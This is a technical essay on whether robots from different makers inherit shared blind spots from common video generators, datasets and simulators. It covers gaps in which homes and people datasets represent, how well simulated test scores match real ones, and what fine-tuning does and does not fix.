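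In *DreamGen*, adding more generated video kept raising robots' average success, which is reassuring about a single round of generation. The results are weaker evidence about variety, because a policy's average can rise while its performance on unusual objects gets worse. Jang and colleagues also did not retrain a generator on its own output and then train a policy on the result.

### Tracing one error to several makers' robots

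*DreamGen* provides evidence that a generator's quality affects the policies trained on its videos. Jang and colleagues trained policies on 7,000 clips from each of several generators and tested them in simulated kitchens. Policies tended to perform better when their clips came from generators that scored higher on following instructions and obeying physics. The researchers also trained three policy designs from different developers (Diffusion Policy, π0 and GR00T N1) on generated video. They compared the designs' success rates but not their mistakes.

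Robot makers that use the same generator could end up with different errors, because each would fine-tune the generator on data from its own robot, reject bad clips by its own rules and train its own model to guess the movements. GR00T N1 processes generated demonstrations as if they came from a separate robot, with their own input and output layers. This may keep some of the errors in the guessed movements from affecting the real robot's controls.

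Fine-tuning may not remove the errors that makers share by starting from the same video generator. When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a generator, they normally trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged, to preserve what it had learned from internet video. This could also preserve any error about how a cup leaves a table. GR00T 2 is built on Cosmos, so a maker that uses it can inherit Cosmos's errors without generating any video.

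Researchers could test whether a video generator passes its errors on to robots by sorting its clips into two sets of equal size that show the same tasks. In one set, objects would rise without contact, and in the other, they would move correctly. Researchers would train two policy designs on each set and record where the gripper closes. If both designs miss the object in the same direction after training on the faulty clips, and neither does after training on the correct ones, the error came from the generator.

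Researchers could measure the extra risk from sharing a generator by repeating the four-policy test with two generators instead of datasets. Cosmos 3 and Wan2.2 would be a poor pair because they share an encoder.

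## Which homes and people are missing from shared robot data?

There is no complete list of the missing homes and people, because developers document rooms and cameras in much more detail than people. Most of the people who recorded the DROID robot dataset worked at research institutions in the United States, and popular image datasets have no category for many household objects used elsewhere. NVIDIA has published videos of thousands of synthetic people without saying how many are children, have dark skin or use a wheelchair. These gaps alone don't show whether robots fail in the missing homes or near the missing people.

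### Where the recordings come from

Khazatsky and colleagues recorded DROID on three continents, but their paper does not break down the recordings by country. Its list of data collectors gives a rough idea. Of the 52 people listed (two more than the paper's own count), 47 worked at institutions in the United States, two in Canada, two in South Korea and one in Scotland. Some of them probably recorded far more than others, so the shares of recordings could be different. Still, DROID's recordings from Asia may all come from a single university, and so may those from Europe. Each recording's data include the building's name and a collector ID, so someone who knows the buildings could work out the real shares.

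The equipment also limited which homes the collectors could use. The robot stood on a wheeled desk and needed mains power, so a cramped room or a home without reliable electricity would have been hard to record. Khazatsky and colleagues encouraged collectors to look for places with many objects and several interesting tasks, which favours well-furnished rooms.

Even the categories for sorting the scenes assume certain furniture. The researchers had an AI model label each scene, and their instructions defined a home kitchen by its refrigerator, sink and tabletop, and a bedroom by its bed. A room where a family sleeps on mats doesn't fit that definition of a bedroom. The researchers checked and relabelled by hand the scenes that the model labelled "other", so such a room would have stayed in the dataset, but the published counts of room types wouldn't reveal it.

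The tests of DROID have a similar slant. They included closing a waffle maker, putting a bag of Doritos on a plate and using a toaster oven. The hardest, cooking lentils, took place in a researcher's own kitchen. Adding DROID to the training data raised average success by 22 percentage points over the next best method, and by 17 points when the researchers altered the tasks. These large gains apply to homes and workplaces much like the ones in the data.

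Open X-Embodiment's geographic coverage probably depends on where its 34 contributing laboratories are. Khazatsky and colleagues report that even in BridgeData V2, a part of the collection designed to be varied, most of the data came from a few scenes in a single laboratory or building. A list of the laboratories' countries could still mislead, because a country can dominate the training data through one very large dataset, such as RT-1 with its two scenes, without many of its homes being shown.

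Human video could come from a much wider range of homes than robot data. Wu and Gao point out that a head-mounted camera is far easier to set up than a robot, so one person can record in many homes. But a dataset can still cover few homes. The 45 home kitchens in EPIC-Kitchens are in only four cities and supplied about 2,000 recordings each on average. EgoDex's 338,000 recordings cover only 194 tabletop tasks. Wu and Gao don't mention the participants' ages, handedness or disabilities when they describe either dataset.

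The newest collections are larger, but size alone is a poor guide to where the data was recorded. Infobae's figures for GR00T 2, for example, break down the training data by recording device, not by country. Researchers could watch a random sample of the human video that NVIDIA has released and note what people cook on, where they sleep and how they store food. This would be more useful than counting countries, because a wealthy flat in Nairobi may have more in common with one in Boston than with a poorer home nearby.

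### One function, many objects

In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) grouped household objects by function, such as sleeping or cleaning teeth, instead of by name, to find out what image datasets leave out. People sleep on a Western bed, a Nepali charpai or a Malawian straw mat, and they clean their teeth with a toothbrush, a chewing stick or their fingers.

The researchers built their atlas from Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs from homes in 63 countries. The households' monthly incomes ranged from about $27 to $19,671, adjusted for differences in prices. A language model described the purpose of each type of object, and other AI models identified the object in each photograph that served this purpose. The researchers then corrected 1,458 object names by hand. Three people from each of seven countries checked a sample of the descriptions against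 photographs and accepted 90%. The finished atlas links 288 objects to 46 functions and supports each link with at least one published source, usually an ethnographic study.

The Dollar Street atlas must also be missing some countries' rarer objects, because it has 4,704 photographs from India but only 45 from Canada, with a median of 407 per country.

Nwatu and colleagues searched the category lists of seven other image datasets for the 100 rarest objects in the atlas, such as the calabash (a container made from a gourd) and the earthen pot.

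| Image dataset | Categories | Rare objects listed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Images | 19,868 | 61 |
| LVIS | 1,230 | 28 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 8 |
| Dollar Street | 291 | 5 |
| COCO | 80 | 2 |
| YFCC100M (artifacts) | 325 | 1 |
| GeoDE | 40 | 0 |

Of the 100 objects, 34 were missing from all seven lists and another 33 appeared in only one.

These figures count object names, so they can miss objects that a dataset pictures but never names. All 100 objects come from Dollar Street's photographs, but only five are on its list of categories, because Dollar Street files clay pots and cooler boxes under "refrigerator". An AI model compared the labels with the photographs and found a mismatch in 38% of cases on average. The published counts of objects in DROID also rely on names, so they could similarly differ from what its images show.

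The policies that Khazatsky and colleagues trained on DROID used an image encoder pretrained on ImageNet, which lists only 8 of the 100 objects. The encoder can still help the robot see the other 92, because it learns edges, shapes and textures that are useful for many objects outside its list. A calabash, for example, looks a lot like a bowl. But ImageNet gives the robot little help in telling what a calabash is for.

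The name used for an object also affects how well a model matches pictures to words. Nwatu and colleagues tested CLIP, which scores how well a text describes an image, and found that it did worse on photographs from poorer homes. Replacing the object's name with a description of its function narrowed CLIP's performance gap between high-income and low-income homes by a median of 6 percentage points.

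All of these tests used CLIP, a vision-language model, not a robot, but they suggest an experiment with robots. In a home with a clay cooling pot, a robot might do nothing when told to "put the milk in the refrigerator", but do better when told to put it "where food stays cool". Better wording can help the robot find the pot, but not open it. A policy that has practised pulling refrigerator doors still has no practice in lifting a clay lid, and one that can straighten a duvet may not be able to roll up a straw mat. Researchers would need to test recognition and handling separately, because more web images could fix recognition without helping much with handling.

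Makers that use completely different robot recordings could still share these gaps. Nwatu and colleagues cite several studies showing that large image-text datasets contain far more from North America and Europe than from Africa, South Asia and parts of Latin America. They also point out that the filters developers apply to web data tend to remove some of the little data that comes from underrepresented regions. If two makers start from vision models trained on similar web images, both robots may fail to recognise the same clay pot, and switching brands would not help the family that owns it. But a heavy round pot may also be difficult for any two-fingered gripper to hold, so two robots dropping it would not be enough to show that the data was at fault.

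### Demonstrators and bystanders

People matter to a robot as *demonstrators* and as *bystanders*. A demonstrator shows the robot what to do, and the policy copies that person's habits. A bystander is someone the robot has to notice and avoid. A dataset can represent one group well and the other badly.

DROID's demonstrators steered the arm with the controllers of a virtual-reality headset. They chose which side of the cup to grasp, how fast to move and what to do first, so their choices shape every movement even if their hands don't appear in the images. Everyone on DROID's list of collectors also co-wrote the paper, so a policy trained on the data copies robotics researchers. Somebody with the use of one hand might steady a jar against a wall before unscrewing the lid. That would be a useful demonstration for a robot with one arm, but researchers with two working hands may never think of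 it.

Software that processes first-person human video has to track the hands. Wu and Gao fitted a standard five-fingered digital hand to each video and reduced it to a line drawing of the joints, which they gave their video model as a guide to the hand's movement. The drawing contains no skin colour or texture, so the model should be able to learn the same movement from different people's hands.

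However, the digital hand has five fingers, so it may fit badly if a demonstrator has lost a finger or wears a prosthesis. Wu and Gao also discarded videos in which too little of the skeleton was visible, and a badly fitted hand might be more likely to fail that check. *Cosmos 3* describes a similar format, which records each wrist's movement and the fingertips' positions. Researchers could check whether such filters exclude particular people by comparing how many videos they discard for different groups of demonstrators.

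DROID's collectors tried to keep bystanders out of view. A policy trained on this data could learn what a toddler looks like from image-text pretraining, but it would still need to learn to stop for one.

### Synthetic people

Simulators can add bystanders to training data without putting anyone at risk. NVIDIA built SDG-SynHuman, one of the simulated datasets used to train Cosmos 3, from 4,050 digital people and 8,184 animations. Each of its 236,937 clips shows one to nine people, so each digital person appears in at least 58 clips on average.

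The page accompanying NVIDIA's *SDG-SynHuman* dataset (2026) reports that 13.96% of the clips are shot from the viewpoint of a character in the scene and 2.77% from overhead. It gives no such figures for the people's ages, body shapes, skin tones, clothing or mobility aids. The 4,050 digital people may well include children and wheelchair users, but a robot maker can't tell from the page. The files with each clip list the people in it, so someone could count them.

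NVIDIA advises developers to test models trained on SDG-SynHuman with representative real-world data before using them in products. This is sensible, but developers need to know who is in the synthetic data to decide which groups of real people to test the models on most carefully.

Developers can also use the structured prompts for Cosmos 3 to specify a person's age, gender, clothing and skin tone, so a maker could request an 80-year-old woman in a long coat. Whether she would walk like an 80-year-old depends on what Cosmos learned from other video. If Cosmos gives older women a young woman's stride, the people in the maker's dataset would look varied but move in much the same way.

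Other synthetic datasets have far fewer people. The traffic dataset SDG-DriveSim has eight pedestrian models with three animation variations. According to *Cosmos 3*, 33.5% of its clips belong to the two scenario categories that centre on pedestrians. Even if each of those clips showed only one pedestrian, each pedestrian model would appear in about 11,000 of them on average. A generator could learn those eight people very well without learning much about pedestrians in general.

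NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Sim also includes digital people. Its documentation page *Prop Assets* shows four: a male and a female police officer, a male doctor and a male construction worker. All four have "adult" in their file names, and developers can change the colours of their clothes. Another version of the page describes them as "a few" of the characters available, so the library could also include children or wheelchair users.

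NVIDIA seems to have originally added human characters to Isaac Sim to simulate workplaces. The Robot Report described them at the time as stacking packages and pushing carts. Using only adult characters is reasonable in a factory simulation, but it becomes a problem if a company uses the same characters to train a robot for homes.

The same characters can reach robot makers by a second route. *Cosmos 3* reports that the workers in SDG-Warehouse, another of its simulated datasets, came from Isaac Sim's character library. About 23% of the dataset's clips show a forklift nearly hitting a person. If one maker trains in Isaac Sim and another trains on Cosmos video, their robots could still learn about near misses from the same digital workers. NVIDIA chose workers and motions from the library to vary people's appearance and gait, so the clips are probably better than ones with a single repeated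 worker, but they can't be more varied than the library.

There is some evidence that synthetic people are less useful than other synthetic data. Cosmos 3's score for videos of people fell from 85.46 to between 84.77 and 85.08 after training on any of the simulated datasets. Even SDG-SynHuman lowered the score, by 0.38 points. NVIDIA says this is because simulators don't yet reproduce the subtleties of how real people look, move and behave.

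That is plausible, but SDG-SynHuman also caused the smallest drop, and SDG-PhyxSim, the dataset of colliding objects, caused the largest. Perhaps any extra training on computer graphics makes generated people slightly less realistic, and clips that contain people partly offset this. The differences are small, and the score covers people in general, so it doesn't measure whether Cosmos draws some groups worse than others.

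### How to measure who a robot misses

A high average can hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose a robot's person detector finds 99% of standing adults but only 80% of wheelchair users, and 2% of the people in the test use wheelchairs. The overall result is

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 98.6%

which looks excellent, although the detector misses wheelchair users 20 times as often as everyone else. Testers therefore have to report each group separately, and they need enough people in the smallest group to measure its rate.

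Testers also have to allow for how hard each person is to see. At the same distance, a one-metre-tall child appears only 57% as tall in the image as a 1.75-metre adult. A detector might miss more children because they look smaller, even if it trained on plenty of them. Testers can check this by comparing a child 2.3 metres away with an adult 4 metres away, since they appear about equally tall. If the detector still misses more children, their height in the image can't be the reason. The same applies to a wheelchair user half hidden by a table, or to people with different skin tones in a dark corridor. Testers should match the obstruction, lighting and clothing before they attribute a difference to the training data.

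Missing someone in a single image may do no harm, because the robot soon gets another. If a detector had an independent 20% chance of missing a person in each image, it would miss them in ten images in a row only about once in 10 million attempts. A blind spot would make the misses much less independent, because a detector that doesn't recognise somebody in a reclining wheelchair in one image is likely to miss them in the next, which looks almost identical. Testers should therefore count how often the robot goes a whole approach without noticing a person, rather than how many images it gets wrong.

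Testing for a shared blind spot would also require running several makers' robots past the same people and counting the people all the robots miss. Child-sized dummies and recorded video would make this safer, though a dummy that doesn't move like a child could give misleading results.

### Why a gap in the data may do no harm

A policy can recognize kinds of homes and people that are missing from its robot recordings. Physical Intelligence's experiment with π0.5 suggests that this can come from web data, which helped mainly with unfamiliar objects. A vision model trained on web images has probably learned what wheelchairs and toddlers look like, even if no robot dataset includes them.

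This protection is probably weakest for homes that web data also underrepresents. A waffle maker missing from the robot recordings is probably common online, but 34 of the atlas's rare objects had no category in any of the seven image datasets. The π0.5 experiment didn't compare objects from different regions or incomes, so it doesn't show how much web data would help with an object like a calabash.

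Answering these questions with robots would require experiments that vary the homes or the people, and none of the tests described here did that. Khazatsky and colleagues made their DROID tasks harder by adding distracting objects, replacing familiar objects with new ones and moving a camera, but they didn't add a bystander. Nwatu and colleagues measured how well CLIP matches images with text, and NVIDIA scored the quality of videos. A robot might do better than these results suggest, for example because it can look at an object from several angles, or worse, because it also has to pick the object up.

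For bystanders, a robot may also have separate safety sensors that stop it whatever the policy does. The chance that the robot fails to stop is then

P(policy misses the person) × P(sensor misses the person, given that the policy did)

If the policy misses a wheelchair user in 1 of every 5 approaches and the sensor independently misses the user in 1 of every 1,000, both will miss the user in 1 of every 5,000.

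The second term matters most. A backup camera whose detector learned from the same images as the policy might miss mostly the same people, and would then add little protection for those who need it most. A pressure-sensitive bumper responds to a child or a wheelchair whether or not either appeared in any training data, but only once the robot has touched them. That contact may be acceptable from a slow, light arm but dangerous from a heavy one carrying a pan of hot water.

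## Can a shared simulator find the faults it helped to create?

A simulator can expose many of a policy's faults, but it tends to miss the ones caused by its own errors. A robot trained and tested with the same wrong physics can pass every simulated test and still drop a real object. Researchers have compared several simulators with real robots and found matches ranging from poor to very good. However, the usual measures of that match can give a perfect score even when every robot fails at a real task that looks easy in simulation.

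### A jar with too much friction

Suppose a simulator contains a 400-gram glass jar with a friction coefficient of 0.6, but the real value is 0.35. For a robot to hold the jar between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least mg ÷ 2μ, where m is the mass, g is gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. That is 3.3 newtons in the simulator and 5.6 newtons in reality.

The maker varies friction by 20% in training, from 0.48 to 0.72. The most slippery simulated jar needs 4.1 newtons, so the policy learns to press with 4.5. The policy then lifts all 1,000 simulated jars in a test with the same range of friction, but the real robot drops every jar.

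A second maker that uses the same simulated jar could get the same perfect score and have the same failure. Comparing the two makers' test reports wouldn't reveal the problem.

The same simulator could still expose this fault if the testers tried a friction coefficient of 0.3, because holding the jar would then require a grip force of 6.5 newtons. But they would have to suspect the friction first. If the real problem were a wet label sliding off the glass, and the simulator modeled the jar and label as one solid piece, no setting would expose it.

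World models can have the same problem. If a policy learned to miss the cup because its generated training clips showed cups rising untouched, a test in the same world model may also show the cup rising untouched.

FieldAI and Skild AI generate training data with Cosmos and test in NVIDIA's simulators. Cosmos 3 was trained partly on Isaac Sim clips, so the companies' training and testing may already share some errors, though NVIDIA's announcement doesn't give enough detail to check.

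### Three ways to test a policy without a robot

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER to test policies trained on real recordings. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the simulated joints until the arm followed the same path as the real one. They also placed the simulated arm and objects in front of a photograph of the real scene, and copied real colours and textures onto them. They estimated the objects' physical properties more roughly, using friction values typical of each material and taking many of the densities from Google or GPT-4.

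Isaac Lab-Arena is NVIDIA's software for building and running large numbers of simulated tests. *Isaac Lab* describes it as connecting directly to tools for generating data, training policies and running them on robots. These connections save work, but they also make it easy to train and test a policy with the same objects and physics. Other developers deliberately combine training and testing, as in *SimFoundry* (2026), which presents software that generates scenes for both.

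A world model can replace the physics engine. The policy receives an image and chooses a movement, the world model generates the images that would follow, and the policy responds to those. A person or a program then judges whether the robot succeeded. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses a version of Cosmos in this way to test policies for a surgical robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) fine-tunes the company's video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings and uses it to test policies for a two-armed robot.

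### How a perfect match can hide a failure

Researchers usually check a simulated test by running several policies both in simulation and on a real robot. They then report two measures. Let Sᵢ be policy i's success rate in simulation and Rᵢ its success rate in reality. The *Pearson correlation* is

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) ÷ √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²]

where S̄ and R̄ are the averages over all policies. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

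*Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which Li and colleagues introduced with SIMPLER, measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies:

MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ

where N is the number of policies. If simulation and reality put policies i and j in different orders, vᵢⱼ is the real difference between them, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|. Otherwise it is 0. An MMRV of 0 therefore means that the simulator made no ranking mistakes that matter.

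The next table gives invented success rates for three policies, with the simulated rate first and the real rate second.

| Policy | Lift a mug | Lift a plate | Lift a jar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% / 80% | 90% / 70% | 90% / 0% | 90% / 50% |
| B | 80% / 70% | 70% / 50% | 90% / 0% | 80% / 40% |
| C | 70% / 50% | 60% / 40% | 80% / 0% | 70% / 30% |

The averages give r = 1 and an MMRV of 0, the best possible results. Yet every simulated score is too high, and none of the policies can lift a real jar. If the simulator had ranked B above A, each would have a violation of 0.1, and the MMRV would be 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.07.

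Calculating the measures for the jar alone wouldn't help. The real scores are all 0, and because they don't differ, the MMRV is 0 whatever the simulator predicts and the correlation is undefined. So neither measure can detect a failure that all the policies share.

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* also defines the *mean bias error*, the average of Sᵢ − Rᵢ. In the invented example it is 40 percentage points, which would alert the maker to a problem. Reporting it for each task would also show that the problem involves the jar.

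Real results can look similar. When Li and colleagues tested three policies on putting an aubergine in a basket, r was 0.99 and the MMRV was 0, but one policy succeeded 43% of the time in simulation and 23% in reality. For stacking blocks, both measures were perfect, although two of the policies never succeeded and the third succeeded in only 3 of 24 real attempts.

### How well simulated scores match real ones

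The table gives the published results for several simulated tests. The rows use different robots, tasks and policies, so they don't form a ranking.

| Test | What it compares | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, 2024 | 6 policies, average of three groups of tasks | 0.924 | 0.056 |
| SIMPLER scenes rebuilt in Isaac Sim, 2024 | 5 policies picking up a coke can | 0.973 | 0.064 |
| SIMPLER, 2026 | 5 newer policies | 0.402 | 0.128 |
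| VLA-Arena, which uses MuJoCo, 2026 | The same 5 newer policies | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM, which uses Isaac Sim, 2026 | The same 5 newer policies | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| Veo, 2025 | One policy under several kinds of scene change | 0.86 | 0.06 |

SIMPLER's 2024 results are encouraging, but all the policies it tested were trained on real recordings, so they could not have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. The results may not carry over to a policy trained in the same simulator.

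Li and colleagues also checked whether wrong physical values would spoil the test. They varied the gripper's friction coefficient from 0.25 to 2.0 and the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams. The MMRV was 0.031 for every combination, and r stayed between 0.957 and 0.990. They reasonably conclude that SIMPLER can rank policies without exact physics. But this also means that neither measure can identify the correct friction, even across an eightfold range. An empty can is also very light, and almost any firm grip would hold it, so a heavy jar would be a tougher test.

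*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three test suites using five newer policies, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The real trials used DROID's robot setup. SIMPLER matched real results much less closely than in 2024, but the policies and tasks had also changed. The rankings from the real trials are also uncertain, because each policy had only five attempts per task and type of change.

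In the same experiment, the main cause of robot failure depended on the test suite. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most. In VLA-Arena, rearranging the objects had the largest effect, and unfamiliar objects mattered much less. SIMPLER didn't test unfamiliar objects. A maker that relied on either VLA-Arena or SIMPLER could therefore underestimate the weakness most relevant to a gap in its training data.

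Fine-tuning the policies on a few demonstrations from REALM raised REALM's correlation with reality from 0.785 to 0.878. *PolaRiS* (2025), which turns video scans of real rooms into simulated scenes, also trains policies partly on simulated data to improve the match. This probably helps because the policy gets used to computer-generated images, but the policy could also learn the simulator's friction. A maker could fine-tune a copy for testing and sell the original, but then it wouldn't have tested the policy it sold.

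Choromanski and colleagues checked Veo's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. Veo ranked eight versions of Google's policy accurately in familiar scenes. For the best version, it also correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would hurt performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object most. Comparing policies on unfamiliar objects was harder because all of them did badly. Each test lasted only eight seconds, and Google was evaluating its own tool.

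The closest evidence here for Isaac Lab-Arena comes from REALM and the Isaac Sim version of SIMPLER. Neither validates Arena as a whole, because each developer chooses the scenes, objects and settings, so a robot maker would have to compare its own Arena test results with its robots' real-world performance.

### Robots that slid along walls

The clearest example of an error shared by training and testing comes from robot navigation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues trained nine policies to drive a small wheeled robot to a given point. They scanned a real room, rebuilt it in the simulator Habitat and tested the policies on the same routes in both.

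In Habitat, a robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping. The simulator measured the distance travelled as a straight line between the start and end of the slide, even if that line passed through the wall. Policies learned to cut corners this way because it made their routes look shorter. The real robot had bump sensors that stopped it when it touched a wall.

Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between the two was only 0.18. Switching sliding off in the simulated test, with the same trained policies and no simulated motor noise, raised the correlation to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of policy pairs ranked in the wrong order in simulation fell from 9 to 5 out of 36.

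Some of the nine policies had trained with sliding and others without, so comparing the two groups can show the effect of sharing the error. The table gives each group's average from the published route scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Policies | Simulated, sliding on | Simulated, sliding off | Real room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trained with sliding | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 6 trained without sliding | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

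With sliding on, the simulator overstated the scores of policies trained with sliding by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.08 for the others. A shared error should produce this kind of gap, but the groups are small and also differed in how much motor noise they trained with. The policies trained with sliding did no worse in the real room, so the main harm was to the accuracy of the test.

The corrected figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings and chose the one that best matched these nine policies in this one room. They didn't test those settings on new policies or in another building.

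Later researchers benefited from the discovery. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) switched sliding off for the same reason.

### Why makers should still test in simulation

Simulated tests are far faster than real ones. Kadian and colleagues' real trials took 40.5 hours, with a person watching, while the simulated trials took less than a minute. A simulator can also repeat exactly the same scene for every policy, which makes small differences between them easier to detect.

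Some tests are too risky to run on a real robot. Li and colleagues stopped testing one poorly trained policy on real drawers after two attempts because the policy might have damaged the robot, but they could still test it in simulation. Choromanski and colleagues used Veo to create scenes with hazards. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to shut the lid. The researchers then recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

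Simulated tests have also predicted less obvious faults. In SIMPLER, Octo was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's own arm. When Li and colleagues wrapped the real arm in gift paper to check this, Octo's success rate at picking up a coke can fell from 29% to 0%, while RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%. In Veo, a policy told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush reached for a banana instead, much like the policies that reached for a coke can instead of a spoon.

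These successes all involved policies trained on real recordings. They show that a simulator can find faults that came from somewhere else, such as a gap in the demonstrations. A maker that trains on DROID and tests in a physics simulator gets a fairly independent check on DROID's gaps, but only if the test includes the objects that DROID lacks.

Errors can also make robots look worse. The Isaac Sim version of SIMPLER gave one policy a 41% success rate at picking up the can, compared with 85% in reality, and Veo's predictions were also generally too low. A policy trained on real images may struggle with simulated ones. Overstated scores are a greater risk when a policy is tested in the same simulator it trained in, as the sliding robots were.

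### What a second simulator or a real robot adds

A second simulator helps if its errors differ from those of the first. If a policy lifts a jar in one simulator and drops it in the other, at least one simulator is wrong, and the maker knows to test the jar on a real robot.

A simulator with a different name can still have the same faults. Li and colleagues presented their Isaac Sim results as evidence that the choice of simulator wasn't critical for their tasks. But Isaac Sim and SAPIEN, their usual simulator, both ran the physics engine PhysX, and the researchers selected the same contact solver in both. Even a different engine wouldn't reveal the jar's fault if the maker copied the friction value along with the jar. Separate teams can also make the same choice. Several other navigation simulators let robots slide along walls, as Habitat did.

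Trials on real robots don't depend on an estimate of friction. *X2Real* (2026) points out that they automatically include sensor noise, contact and control delays, although the number of robots and rooms limits how many trials researchers can run.

Real trials also reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) describes trials in which a four-legged Spot robot looked for objects in a university building. It succeeded in 45.5% of 66 trials, compared with 53.9% in an earlier simulated test. The robot failed to detect glass walls, and an operator had to stop it twice as it tried to walk through one. It also never found the microwave, the projector or the whiteboard marker. The building, the objects and parts of the software differed from those in the simulation, so simulator error can't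 explain the whole difference in success rate.

Makers can reduce the labor of real trials. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a robot arm that runs its own tests. Its results matched those of human-run trials more closely than the SIMPLER simulator's did. RoboArena divides the work among several universities.

A few real trials are enough to expose a large error. If the robot lifted the jar 90% of the time, as the simulator predicts, it would fail five times in a row only once in 100,000 sets of five attempts. So the maker could try many kinds of object a few times each, starting with those whose physical properties are hardest to estimate. It could also check the friction without a robot, by placing the jar on a sheet of the gripper's padding and tilting the sheet. At a friction coefficient of 0.6, the jar should start to slide at about 31°, but the real jar would slide at about 19°.

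Rare faults are much harder to find this way. If a robot drops the jar once in 100 attempts, the maker needs about 300 real attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a drop.

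## Do fine-tuning and new data remove inherited blind spots?

Makers usually fine-tune a pretrained policy on their own data, so two robots that start from the same policy might end up sharing few faults. Fine-tuning repairs faults on the tasks a maker records, but the repair often fails when the lighting, object or room changes. Fine-tuning can also damage skills the policy already had. Broad new data works better. The experiments below measured how often policies succeed, not whether different makers' policies fail on the same tasks.

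### Toyota's blind trials

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Toyota Research Institute researchers pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, 1,150 of which came from a selection of Open X-Embodiment. They then fine-tuned it on one task at a time and compared it with policies of the same design trained only on that task.

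Each policy made 50 attempts at each real task in each set of conditions. The evaluators didn't know which policy they were running, the order was random, and an image overlay helped them arrange the objects the same way each time.

In simulation, pretraining helped most when conditions changed. On 16 tasks that also appeared in the pretraining data, the fine-tuned policy was clearly better than the one trained from scratch on 3 tasks in normal conditions and on 10 when lighting, textures and camera positions changed. On real robots, it was clearly better in 2 of 3 comparisons in normal conditions and 2 of 5 in changed ones, and never clearly worse. On a new task, setting a breakfast table, a policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations outperformed one trained from scratch on all of them.

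DROID seems to help in a similar way. In *Hi3R-VLA* (2026), pretraining on DROID raised a policy's success rate by 17.1 percentage points in simulated scenes with random variations, and by less in clean scenes. *ProgressVLA* (2026) tested a program that estimates how much of a task a robot has completed. Under changed lighting, its estimates correlated with actual progress at 0.95 after pretraining and fine-tuning, and at 0.81 when it was trained from scratch.

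These results suggest that a common origin does more good than harm on average, but with exceptions. When Toyota's fine-tuned policy tried to turn a cup upside down in simulation, it succeeded only 33.5% of the time, and in 89 of 200 attempts the robot never left its starting position. The researchers had found elsewhere that motionless frames at the start of demonstrations make it harder for policies to start moving. They removed those frames from the simulated fine-tuning data but not from the pretraining data, so the policy may have inherited the problem from pretraining. But the pretrained policy did much better on this task before fine-tuning, so inheritance can't be the whole explanation.

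The trials are also a limited test of blind spots. The simulated changes mostly affected how things looked, not how slippery or heavy they were. The policies trained "from scratch" used the same design as the others, including an image encoder from CLIP, so they too relied on shared inputs. A coding error also scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly, and a smaller test in simulation suggested that fixing it would have improved the pretrained policy's performance in changed conditions.

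Toyota's results support part of the objection. The researchers concluded that a maker with a lot of data for its own task may need less pretraining data, so a policy's origin probably matters less as the maker adds recordings. But many makers don't have that much data. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* that developers often fine-tune on fewer than 100 demonstrations or a few hours of data, whereas tens or hundreds of hours can produce a robust policy.

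It is also hard to tell which faults fine-tuning removed. *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), by the company X Square Robot, points out that developers almost always report results only after fine-tuning. To show that fine-tuning removed a blind spot, they would have to run the same tests before and after.

### What narrow fine-tuning repairs and breaks

Suppose a maker discovers that its robot drops glass cups. It records 50 demonstrations of the robot lifting one type of glass cup from one counter, and fine-tunes the policy until the robot's movements match them. The robot can now lift that cup. But the policy may have learned where the cup stands instead of how to hold glass, and it may have lost skills that the 50 demonstrations didn't use.

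Yadav and colleagues took a VLA pretrained on 117 simulated tasks and fine-tuned it on about 45 demonstrations of a new one. Success on the new task rose, but success on 20 of the old tasks fell as fine-tuning continued. The policy also did much worse on the new task when the researchers moved the objects, changed the background or added clutter. Too much fine-tuning hurt performance even in the unchanged scene, probably because the policy couldn't recover from small mistakes that the demonstrations didn't include.

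A maker that retests old tasks only in their original scenes can easily overlook this damage. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned π0 on simulated tasks one after another, while replaying some recordings of the earlier ones. In the original scenes, learning new tasks changed average success on the old ones by less than 4 percentage points. In the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus, success on the old tasks fell by 40 to 48 points in three groups of tasks and by 16 in the fourth. It often dropped to nearly zero after the policy had learned only one or two more tasks.

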